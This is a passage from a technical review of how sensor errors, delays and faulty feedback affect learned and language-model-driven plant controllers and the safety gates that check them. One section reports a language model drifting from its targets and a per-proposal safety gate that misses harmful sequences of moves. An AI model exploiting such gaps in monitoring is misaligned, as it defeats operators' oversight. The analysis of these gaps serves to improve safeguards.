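| Other faults | Plant stops without the sensor fault | Plant stops with it |
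|---|---|---|
| Bottoms pump trip | 48.7 min | 49.9 min |
| Reflux drum leak | 46.2 min | 46.7 min |
| Restricted hydrogen vent | 177.8 min | 176.5 min |
| Loss of condenser cooling and reflux pump trip | 20.4 min | 20.4 min |

In the first two rows, the other fault also starts two or three minutes later when the sensor fault is present, which explains the slight delay. Therefore, only 25 of the 500 runs test the sensor fault by itself, and the overall count of stops mostly reflects pump, leak and cooling faults.

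### Faults that did little harm

Bad measurements don't always lead to bad results. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulates ventilation in a 20-zone building over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller boosts the ventilation if the measured carbon dioxide is at least 1,000 ppm. A reference controller applies the same rule to the true concentration.

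With ordinary sensor drift and noise, the two controllers disagreed on 2.59% of decisions, averaged over 100 paired runs. With eight times the drift, they disagreed on 7.00% (50 runs), but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. An on/off rule tolerates many errors because an error changes the decision only if it pushes the reading across the threshold. At ordinary drift, there were also almost as many missed boosts as needless ones. When an optimizer moves a setpoint until an estimate reaches its target, any error in the estimate shifts the setpoint. In the hydrotreater, each degree of thermocouple error changed the bed temperature by a degree.

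Saad Saoud also tried a common remedy, replacing each reading with the median of the last three. Disagreement with the reference controller rose from 2.59% to 6.31% with no meaningful benefit, probably because the median responds late to real changes.

Random noise can also be fairly harmless. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tested a learned rule that controls the flow around a cylinder using one measurement, the lift force. Noise as large as 59% of the signal's natural scale reduced the rule's gain by only 0.20 percentage points, about 5% of its effect. The score used the true forces, so the noise could not distort it. The reason is that noise that averages zero pushes the controller in both directions, while a bias keeps pushing it in one. This was a flow experiment, but the same reason probably applies in a process plant.

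*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested the effect of missing readings by withholding recent sensor data from a learned model of a treatment plant in 64 test periods. A brief loss of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised the ammonium error by 6.3% and the nitrate error by 9.6%. However, no controller acted on the predictions. The model's inputs also marked which readings were missing, but they would not mark those from a frozen sensor that still has the status "good".

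### A language model that writes distillation setpoints

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model choose setpoints for a simulated distillation column every 5 minutes. The column separates two substances. Its top product should be 99% the lighter one, and its bottom product 1%. Changing either the heat or the returned liquid affects the purity of both products.

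Rosenthal compared four arrangements on the same column:

- ordinary control loops with fixed setpoints
- a linear MPC
- a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that sends purity setpoints to the same kind of MPC
- the same language model with a safety gate that checks each proposal

At each decision, the language model receives the purities, flows and feed conditions and returns two purity setpoints with a written reason. Simple rules reject impossible values. The score is the deviation from the purity targets summed over time, so lower is better.

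In the target-reaching test, the column starts away from its targets, at 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition. The targets stay the same. The error of the language model without the gate was about 0.36 times the MPC's, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.361. Rosenthal attributes this to the MPC's linear approximation, which fits poorly here, and to the language model's ability to plan a new route. But about 416 of the 800 runs failed to finish, so the advantage may apply only to the easier cases. With a second language model, 767 of the 800 runs failed.

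In the disturbance test, the column starts on target and the feed rate changes by 20% or the feed composition by 10%. The language model's error was about 10 times the MPC's (10.18, or 16.03 at the upper end of the confidence interval). The second language model was also worse, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.

One problem was that the language model sometimes treated a disturbed purity as its new target. At one operating point, it did this in 6 of 10 runs, following the column further and further from specification. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction to the prompt, it did so in none of 10 runs.

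### The gate and its interventions

Before a proposal takes effect, the gate copies the complete state of the simulated column, 82 numbers giving the composition and amount of liquid at each stage. It then simulates the next 30 minutes with the new setpoints, holding the feed at its current value. Nine constraints cover purities, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and actuator ranges. If the forecast violates any of them, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last setpoints it accepted.

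Rosenthal tested this in 250 runs, 50 of them without the gate for comparison. Each combination of operating point and disturbance had 10 seeds. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the correct targets | 318 |
| Replaced the correct targets with themselves | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted setpoint to use | 51 |

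Of the 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the target for the top product was set at the upper safety limit of 99%, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision even though the language model had proposed exactly the right targets. A small back-off from the limit, which an MPC engineer would normally include, should prevent most of these blocks.

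The gate was much more useful where the language model followed the disturbed purities. At the worst operating point, it reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. It did not bring the column back to its targets, though, because checking one proposal at a time cannot catch a harmful sequence of moves that each look acceptable. The early proposals were each only slightly wrong, and their 30-minute forecasts satisfied all nine constraints. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted setpoint had already drifted.

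### A gate with the same faulty sensors

Rosenthal's experiments include no sensor faults, and the gate's design would make its results hard to apply to cases with such faults. Even if an analyzer displayed the wrong purity, the gate would start its forecast from the true purity, which it copies from the simulator's memory and which no instrument in a real plant can provide.

The simulated check in *OperAItor* has the same advantage because it copies the true state. It also copies any active faults, so its forecast already includes the effect of the false pressure reading. Engineers at a real plant could include that effect only after diagnosing the fault. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they did not test errors in the estimated state.

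Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, describe how to get a starting state for such forecasts in a real plant. A state observer runs a simulator alongside the plant with the same inputs and adjusts the simulator until its outputs match the plant's measurements. Engineers then assume that the unmeasured quantities match as well. If a measurement is wrong, the observer adjusts the simulator to match the wrong value.

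Suppose the hydrotreater's thermocouple reads 5 °C low, so the display shows 350 °C when the true bed temperature is 355 °C. The limit is 365 °C. A difficult feed arrives, and the optimizer proposes heating the bed by 12 °C.

| Starting state of the gate | Bed temperature now | Forecast after the move | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the plant | 355 °C | 367 °C | Block |
| Estimate based on the faulty thermocouple | 350 °C | 362 °C | Allow |

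The gate with the faulty thermocouple allows the move because the bed appears to stay 3 °C below its limit, but the bed ends up 2 °C above it. The gate would still block a proposal to heat the bed by 20 °C, which is dangerous even if the reading is correct. But it would miss moves that are unsafe only because the reading is wrong, and those are the moves that a measurement error causes.

The observer can add another error. Because the inlet temperature is correct, the simulator predicts a hotter bed than the thermocouple shows. The observer might make the two agree by lowering its estimate of catalyst activity, which reduces the predicted heat from the reaction. The forecast would then also underestimate how much extra heat the reaction releases when the bed gets hotter. An engineer who tracks the activity estimate could notice that it has dropped for no good reason. A gate with an independent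 thermocouple would avoid the problem.

Measurement error would also matter for the blocks that Rosenthal did observe. The overshoots beyond the 99% limit were about 0.004 to 0.06 percentage points. An analyzer error of 0.1 percentage points is larger than any of these, so it could determine whether the gate detected a violation.

Alhazmi's forward simulation is more realistic in one respect, because it isn't given the true disturbance. The plant still stayed within its limits, which suggests that a forecast can be useful even when the feed is unknown. The result doesn't show how well a forecast works from a wrong starting state. A fairly simple experiment could test this by adding a sensor bias, estimating the state from the biased readings and starting the gate from that estimate. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues,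 2026) provides a free simulated reactor with adjustable faults that could serve as a starting point, though it reports no performance figures.

### Deciding whether to deploy a controller

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use simulation in *DEPLOY-RL* to decide whether a trained RL controller is safe enough to use. They tested the method on a simulated paper machine with 18 sensors and on the Tennessee Eastman process.

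For each controller, the method runs stress tests and concentrates them near the boundary between acceptable and failed operation. A neural network then predicts the probability $\hat{p}$ that the controller will fail under the expected operating conditions. Jang and colleagues compare such predictions with the known results for about 500 other controllers and choose a safety margin $q$ large enough to cover the underestimates in about 90% of those cases. They approve the controller if

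$$\hat{p} + q \le 0.05$$

and reject it if $\hat{p}$ alone is above 0.05. In between, the method abstains and the plant keeps using its conventional controller.

Averaged over the two plants, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a decision on 88.6% of the controllers. Its mathematical guarantee is looser than the measured result, allowing at most a 10% probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe.

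The tests by Jang and colleagues include only a few kinds of imperfect feedback. On the paper machine, they varied sensor noise, actuator delay and drift, but they do not specify whether the drift affects the sensors or the process. On Tennessee Eastman, they used the 21 standard process disturbances together with noise and sticking valves. They list no frozen, missing or constantly biased readings. Passing these tests therefore shows that a controller tolerates sensor noise, but not that it can handle an aged thermocouple.

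The guarantee also depends on the plant meeting the conditions that the designers expected. When the actual conditions differed by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. A sensor fault missing from the tests also departs from the expected conditions, but recalibration might help less there because it needs records of whether the controller succeeded, and a faulty sensor can make a failure look like a success.

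### Delayed inputs

Experiments with delay on process plants are harder to compare. Bloor and colleagues describe an RL controller for a simulated polymerization reactor. The controller's designers added past data to its inputs to overcome process delays. Such a result shows that the controller works with the delay, but it does not show how much the delay would worsen performance without the past data.

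Some simulations remove delay that a real plant would have. *OperAItor* pauses the simulated plant while the language model and the safety check run. Average decision times ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, depending on the combination. At a real plant, almost seven minutes could pass between the reading and the action, and a fast fault could make the decision obsolete. Alhazmi included a decision delay, about three minutes in one published example, so the plant kept changing while the reasoning model ran.

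### Numbers of runs and rates of faults

Simulation is the best way to establish that a measurement error causes a particular harm. Saad Saoud gave every controller the same occupancy, weather and random noise in each paired run, so differences between the controllers came from their decisions. No real plant can repeat a month so exactly. Repeated runs also help separate a real effect from luck, although the number of runs varies widely between studies. Rosenthal ran 10 seeds and found that the language model lost its targets in some runs but not in others. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so they could not have detected this kind of variation between runs.

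All 39 of Alhazmi's runs succeeded, but that still leaves a lot of doubt about how often failures would occur at a plant. If the runs were independent samples of the plant's abnormal situations, 39 successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 7.4%, because $(1 - 0.074)^{39}$ is about 0.05. In fact, the runs were 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each, so they cover less variety than 39 separate situations would.

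The frequency of a fault has to come from plant records, because more simulation runs cannot show it. Suppose a frozen analyzer leads to off-specification product in half of all simulated runs. Given that same result, the plant should expect one such incident a year if analyzers of that type freeze twice a year, but one every twenty years if they freeze once in ten years.

The choice of faults also affects which controller looks best. Saad Saoud states that the fault sizes are design choices rather than estimates from real buildings. *OperAItor* weights each scenario equally, so a safety check that handles pump failures well scores well on them even if the plant's pumps rarely fail and its sensors drift every month. Simulations include only the faults that were programmed, so the results will reflect a forgotten manual override only if a researcher thought to include one.

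## Records and surveys from working plants

Few owners publish what went wrong with a learned controller in a working plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is one of the more open accounts. It describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, let an RL controller named BCOOLER run the cooling at two sites. BCOOLER is old by 2026 standards, but few reports on newer systems give as much detail about the sensors.

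### Two sensors on the same water

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through a building to cool and dry the air. Cooling towers release the heat outside. Fixed rules had previously chosen the setpoints at both sites. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each combination over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded combinations likely to break any of 24 limits on the readings, using a wider margin where the networks disagreed, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

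Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared the controllers only across hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the baseline was better than it would be in most buildings.

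Alternating the controllers by day also gives some protection against measurement error. If a load sensor slowly drifts until it reads 3% high, it does so on both controllers' days, and most of the error cancels when they are compared. The energy savings are therefore fairly convincing. Establishing that both controllers supplied equally cold water is harder.

Each chiller held its setpoint using an internal sensor that measured the water as it left. A second sensor, on the common supply pipe, was used to check that the water stayed within an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). In one case that Luo and colleagues report, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so with a chiller setpoint of 45 °F the pipe sensor read only 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to raise the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the pipe sensor's reading to 45 °F. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, and Luo and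 colleagues count this change among the improvements BCOOLER discovered.

It is an improvement if the pipe sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is the accurate one, the same move breaks the limit:

| | Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | Pipe sensor reads 2 °F low |
|---|---|---|
| True water temperature at a setpoint of 45 °F | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| True water temperature at a setpoint of 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |
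| Pipe sensor at a setpoint of 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| True temperature compared with the limit | At the limit | 2 °F above it |

In the first case the old rules were making the water colder than necessary. In the second they were already at the limit, and BCOOLER saved energy by supplying water that was too warm. BCOOLER gets the same readings in both cases, and the electricity meter shows a saving either way. Luo and colleagues also found that BCOOLER stayed within its limits about as often as the old rules did, but that comparison relies on the limit sensors, so a violation they missed would count as compliance.

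Some evidence supports the harmless explanation. When only one chiller runs, all the water in the supply pipe comes from it, so the two sensors should agree apart from small differences due to their positions. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found that they had drifted apart. In one example, the relation between them changed abruptly when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors, which suggests that the chiller sensors had been faulty. But they give no reading from a third thermometer for the 47 °F case, so the direction of the error there can only be guessed.

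The damage would have been small either way. Engineers commonly estimate that a chiller uses 1 to 2% less power for each °F its water is warmer, so the extra 2 °F cannot explain all of a 9% or 13% saving. People in the building might have noticed slightly damper air. The same kind of error in the hydrotreater's bed temperature would have worse consequences.

Recalibration also makes the earlier training data out of date. Whichever sensor the technicians correct, the pipe sensor will then show 47 °F at a setpoint of 47 °F. Correcting the chiller's sensor warms the water from 45 to 47 °F, while correcting the pipe sensor changes only the reading, because the water was already at 47 °F. BCOOLER retrained every day on all its data, but a day adds only about 300 examples and a month holds about 10,000, so the old relation between the sensors could dominate the training data for weeks.

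### Other faults at the two sites

The archive was recorded under the old rules, which always responded to the same conditions in the same way. As expected with data recorded under control, the early models could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone, and they ignored the settings that BCOOLER was supposed to choose. The models were still accurate on the archive, but the engineers exposed the problem with a few dozen tests based on their knowledge of the equipment, such as whether predicted energy use changes correctly when one of two chillers switches off. They then selected the inputs by hand and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the archive held about ten times as much.

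Luo and colleagues also found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, frozen sensors, and limits in different units from the sensors they applied to. They compiled a checklist from the first site, which made the work at the second much quicker. During operation, automatic checks caught many such faults, and the software could fill a short gap with an earlier reading. Engineers found other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant.

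The old rules took over automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and a person had to flip a switch to give control back. This is a cautious design, but the tolerance applies to readings, so the pipe sensor that might read 2 °F low would never have triggered the takeover. Luo and colleagues show which kinds of fault occur in practice, but they don't give the number of faults or of returns to the old rules, so their account doesn't provide the rates that a simulation study would need.

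### A heating network with too few thermometers

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses how an RL controller performed when it operated a real heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two engines that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the producers and consumers of heat.

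Each tank has three thermometers, at the bottom, middle and top. Lademann and colleagues point out that these cannot show accurately how much heat a tank holds, because hot water settles in layers above cold. In a hypothetical tank, the thermometers are at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the height, and the boundary between hot and cold water is sharp. If the upper two read hot and the lowest reads cold, the boundary is somewhere between the lower two. The tank could then be anywhere from 50% to 83% full of hot water, even though every reading is accurate and up to date.

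A controller could narrow this range by tracking the heat that has gone in and out since a thermometer reading last changed. The Darmstadt controller received the total heat demand but not the heat output of the engines and the boiler, because its designers wanted to imitate the limited instruments of an ordinary factory. They also gave it no forecasts of demand or electricity prices, which a controller needs to decide when to store heat.

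While the factory is in production, the buffer's middle thermometer should read between 45 and 85 °C. If the reading leaves that range, the plant's ordinary rules take over until it returns. This fallback works however badly the learned controller behaves, but it depends on the thermometer being accurate. If the thermometer read 5 °C high, the rules would step in only when the water had cooled to 40 °C.

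Lademann and colleagues compare the controller with the factory's rules over 90 days in a simulator and 3 days in the real network:

| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

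The controller cut costs by 18% in simulation, but in real operation it raised them by about 4% and left the water much further below its target temperature. Only emissions were still slightly better than under rule-based control.

The evidence doesn't establish that the thermometers caused this gap. In the simulator too, the controller kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second engine. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing forecasts and to the way the reward valued future costs. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas, and several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which could mean that the model or the measurements were wrong. The trial lasted only three days, and the real tanks started at different temperatures for each controller. Hanging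 a string of extra thermometers in the storage tank for a week would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much the missing temperature information matters.

### Google's data centres

Google began using a learned system to recommend cooling settings in 2016, and in 2018 it let a new version control the cooling of several data centres directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions and sent its choice to the local control system.

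Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards low-confidence actions, and both the cloud software and the local control system check the remaining actions against safety constraints. The system continuously monitors for violations and automatically moves the plant to a neutral state if one occurs. The cloud and the plant communicate constantly, transfers of control are gradual, ordinary rules serve as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

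Google's public announcement doesn't describe any of the eight safeguards as a check on the sensors. Some would still help, because the constant communication should reveal a lost connection and the confidence estimate might reject an unusual combination of readings. A temperature sensor that reads two degrees low would probably go undetected, because its readings would look ordinary and both constraint checks could use the same sensor. Google may well have validated its sensors without mentioning it in such a short announcement.

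Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below historical performance at launch and about 30% below it after nine months. Plants commonly calculate cooling from the flow of water and the difference between its return and supply temperatures. If that difference is 10 °F and the return sensor drifts up by half a degree, the calculated cooling rises by 5% and the plant appears almost 5% more efficient. Switching the optimizer on and off on alternate days would cancel most of this error, but a comparison with past performance does not. Sensor drift would have to be large and in the same direction at several sites to produce a 30% saving, so most of the saving is probably real.

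Little has become public about the controller since then. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that BCOOLER's core algorithm resembled the one in Google's data centres, which gives some idea of how that controller worked. There seems to be no public count of the 2018 system's sensor faults, automatic transfers or operator takeovers, and it is unclear whether the system still runs in any form.

### Refinery optimizers

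For refineries, almost all the public evidence comes from companies that sell or own the optimizers. Tan describes three of Imubit's applications in the trade magazine PTQ (2026). In one, at an unnamed site, the controller balanced a reactor's yield against its catalyst's life by running the reactor harder while the catalyst was fresh and easing off later to slow the catalyst's decline. Tan reports that total yield over the catalyst's life improved by about 1.9%.

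This gain would be valuable if real, but it is close to the size of ordinary metering errors. Yield is product flow divided by feed flow, so if the product meter reads 1% high and the feed meter 1% low, the yield appears about 2% better than it is. Constant errors would cancel in a comparison with earlier operation, but a shift in readings from recalibrating a meter between the two periods would not. In the article's example, a catalyst cycle lasts a year, so a site can make only one such comparison a year, with a different batch of catalyst and different feed each time. The refinery can probably check the gain against its sales and tank records, but readers can't judge it from the article, which gives no error range for the figure.

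The controller also has to infer the catalyst's condition from other measurements, and, as in the hydrotreater, a drifting thermocouple can look like an ageing catalyst. Tan reports a gain but no count of bad inputs, hours out of service or operator overrides. The claims about the ENEOS crude unit and Aramco's Fadhili gas plant also come from owners and vendors, and likewise focus on what the optimizers do and save.

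The omission may be innocent, since an article about profits doesn't need to list broken thermocouples. But outsiders can't distinguish a plant whose inputs never failed from one whose operators quietly handled the failures, or from one where nobody noticed them. Suncor's engineers published the drift of six temperature transmitters under their conventional MPC, so a plant can report such a fault without revealing much of commercial value. For a closed-loop optimizer, even just the share of time in service and the reason for each interruption would help a great deal.

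### How many soft sensors are in use

Soft sensors have a longer record than learned optimizers. The best count of soft sensors in real plants comes from a 2009 questionnaire on process control that a Japanese research committee sent to its member companies. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report 439 soft sensors. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, puts the number of companies at 15, which works out to an average of about 29 soft sensors each.

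Of the 439 soft sensors, 331 served distillation columns, and most of the rest served reactors. Some form of linear regression was used in 392, and only 3 were neural networks. Many Japanese companies had introduced neural networks during the AI boom of the 1990s, but most of these had disappeared from the plants by 2009. Kano (2023), in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology*, explains that this happened because the plants ran within a narrow range where a linear model was good enough, and engineers found it tiresome to keep rebuilding complicated nonlinear ones.

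A learned optimizer will need rebuilding too, so it could run into the same problems, but the tools have improved a great deal since the 1990s. Kano notes that Gaussian process regression and LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, have recently spread fast, so the shares from 2009 probably no longer hold.

Newer surveys do not replace the old count. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, also drew on questionnaire results, and Kano's 2023 review still cites the 2009 survey. The survey by Lawrence and colleagues is recent and much larger, but it counts publications. Of the 534 it covers, 414 tested a soft sensor on industrial data, and only the 13 already mentioned reported using one in industry. Most of the literature therefore shows that a model can reproduce past plant data, which is easier than staying accurate while a controller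 acts on the model's estimates.

### Why they degrade

In the 2009 questionnaire, the most common problem reported with soft sensors was that accuracy declined as the process changed, which made up 29% of the answers. Changes in operating conditions made up another 7%. The second most common answer was the effort of collecting data, with 22%.

These percentages may come from as few as 14 answers, since all of them are close to multiples of one fourteenth. If so, four answers named the leading problem, and the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 8% to 58%. We can safely conclude that a changing process is a common cause of trouble, but not that it is the most common one.

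The categories also depend on where engineers look for the fault. Kano and Ogawa observe that people in industry assume the soft sensor is wrong when it disagrees with an analyzer, although a blocked sample line can just as well make the analyzer wrong. Some reported soft sensor failures may therefore have been failures of the instruments used to judge them. Lawrence and colleagues describe a more careful routine, in which engineers first check the inputs for sensor failures and transmission problems, and retrain the model only if the inputs are good. This is the right order, though the input check can miss a slow drift.

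Kano and Fujiwara add that nominally identical equipment differs, so a soft sensor built for one unit may not suit another. They also list doubts about reliability, which Kano gives as the reason many plants build a soft sensor but never use it for control. If so, the soft sensors already working in closed loop are better than average, and a plant that connects an optimizer to one of the others should expect worse results.

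### How often they need rebuilding

None of these surveys shows how often plants rebuild their soft sensors. However, a long record exists for a Showa Denko chemical plant in Oita, Japan. One of the plant's soft sensors estimates the concentration of aromatic compounds in a gasoline stream, which the laboratory usually measures only once a day.

Kano and Ogawa describe a test on 300 days of data from 2007. A model that adjusted itself daily with the new laboratory result developed a lasting error after about day 100 because it couldn't keep up with a sudden change in a compressor's pressure. A "just-in-time" model, which builds a small new model for every estimate from similar past data, had a typical error of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for the self-adjusting model.

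The plant later connected a similar just-in-time soft sensor to its MPC, and Kim reports that the combination worked stably for more than two years. Each estimate draws on the 30 newest laboratory results, about a month's worth, and on 395 older ones kept permanently in the database. Before the change, the estimates were so poor that the plant ran its furnace hotter than necessary to be sure of meeting the specification. After it, the soft sensor's typical error fell by 30%, the average distance between the product and its limit fell by 26%, and operating costs fell by about 0.6%. Some laboratory results were beyond the limit, but the plant accepted short violations.

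This is good evidence that a better estimate lets a plant reduce its back-off, but the published comparison is fairly limited. It compares two months in spring and early summer of 2011 with two months in autumn. At a second unit in Oita, steam use in one column fell by 25%. That unit previously had neither a soft sensor nor MPC, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the estimate alone.

Kano wrote in 2023 that several of these soft sensors were still running, roughly a decade after Kim's thesis. Automatically rebuilding a soft sensor can evidently keep its estimates useful for years. But it also adapts the estimates to a drifting thermometer, as in the hydrotreater, so a long record of accurate estimates does not show that the underlying instruments were working properly.

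When equipment changes, the old data may no longer fit, and engineers have to rebuild the soft sensor. Kano cites a soft sensor for printer toner quality that took 40 days to rebuild after such a change. Engineers cut this to 10 days by reusing what the old data had in common with the new. If a plant changed its equipment twice a year, it would lack a properly rebuilt estimate for 80 days a year with the 40-day rebuild and 20 with the 10-day one. During that time, an optimizer that needs the estimate would have to stop or run on an outdated one.

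### Faults that never reach the record

Field evidence can show that a learned controller runs on real instruments and saves energy, and that certain faults occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how often those faults occur. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, looked for field applications of RL outside games, robotics and language model training, and found them rare and seldom well documented. In process industries, Siang and colleagues complain that published case studies often omit how engineers obtained and cleaned their data. Plant staff and data scientists settle these matters among themselves, and the case studies often leave out the faults they removed, which a designer of fault tests would most like to know about.

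The trials are also short compared with the time between faults. BCOOLER ran on alternate days for three months at two sites, or about 90 days in all. Suppose a fault occurs once a year on average at each site and lasts a few hours. The chance that it would occur at least once while BCOOLER was in control is about 22%. For the three days in Darmstadt, the chance is below 1%. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a controller handles rare faults well.

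Longer observation doesn't reveal faults that a plant has no way to detect. Most of the faults found at the BCOOLER sites were missing, frozen, jumping or impossible values, which ordinary validation checks are designed to catch. The drift was found because the plants happened to have two sensors on the same water. A site with a single sensor could have had the same drift and reported none. Incident records are also biased, because plants report off-specification diesel but not diesel that is cleaner than necessary.

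Calibration records are a better source because many plants have technicians note an instrument's error against a reference before they adjust it, so the records include drift that no alarm caught. If the plant also kept the optimizer's inputs and setpoints, an engineer could work out how far the error had moved the process over the preceding months. The start date of the drift would still be uncertain, especially for an instrument that technicians check only every three years.

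## Tracing a loss scenario with STPA from a setpoint move back to its feedback

Engineers can use a hazard analysis to look for measurement errors before they switch the optimizer on, whereas calibration records reveal an error after it has already changed how the plant runs. STPA starts from a dangerous command and works back to the information that would lead a controller to issue it, without needing fault rates.

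### The four steps

The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. In the first, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a ruined reactor, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the hydrotreater, a bed above its temperature limit is a hazard. A failed thermocouple is one possible cause of that hazard, and an analysis that started there could miss the others.

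Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. They then go through every command and ask whether it would be hazardous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long. Each hazardous case is an unsafe control action, and it always includes a context. One for the hydrotreater is:

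*The optimizer raises the inlet temperature setpoint when the bed is within 3 °C of its limit.*

The same move is routine when the bed is 15 °C below its limit.

In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or why a safe command would fail to take effect. A controller may issue an unsafe command because its hardware fails, its algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. According to Leveson and Thomas, the process model can be wrong because the feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the design doesn't include it.

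A scenario that ends with "the feedback was wrong" is unfinished. The analysts must still explain how the feedback could be wrong in that particular plant state, because they can't prevent a cause they haven't found. Leveson and Thomas also warn against simply listing causes such as "sensor failure" or "delay", because a list hides how several small problems combine.

### Four classes of scenario

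The first three steps have fairly strict forms, but practitioners complained that the search for scenarios felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, therefore sorts scenarios by where in the control loop things go wrong:

| Class | Form it takes for the hydrotreater | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The feedback correctly shows that the bed is near its limit, and the optimizer raises the setpoint anyway | The software replaces a reading with a default |
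| 2. Unsafe feedback | The bed is near its limit, and the feedback does not adequately show it | The thermocouple reads low |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The optimizer does not raise the setpoint, but the furnace loop receives a higher one | A gateway delivers an old setpoint after reconnecting |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The furnace loop receives no higher setpoint, but the bed heats up as if it had | A new feed releases more heat |

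The word "adequately" broadens unsafe feedback to include feedback that is missing, late, incomplete or in a form the controller can't use, as well as feedback that is false. Thomas's list of causes that experts named in a real project includes a quantity estimated from something else and a signal outdated by a delay. The soft sensor and the laboratory could cause these same problems in the hydrotreater.

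Thomas asks for causes both with and without a failure. To find those without one, the analyst assumes that the sensor worked as specified and determines what it must have sensed to produce the misleading output. The analyst then asks how the plant could create that condition while in the dangerous state.

### Mars Polar Lander

An accident of this kind probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The lander was to descend on rocket engines and shut them down within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, so that they wouldn't tip it over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs signalled contact. The computer read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two "touchdown" readings in a row from any leg as a landing.

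*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs what probably happened. At about 1,500 metres the legs unfolded, and the jolt made at least one sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second. The software stored this as a landing. At 40 metres, the radar enabled the engine cut-off, and the software checked the sensors' health. The check would have rejected a sensor that was signalling contact in mid-air, but by then the sensor correctly read "no touchdown", so the software marked it as good. The stored landing was still in memory, so the software shut the engines down. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 instead of the planned 2.4.

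The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister spacecraft at Mars-like temperatures. Both times, the false signal lasted long enough to have shut down the engines.

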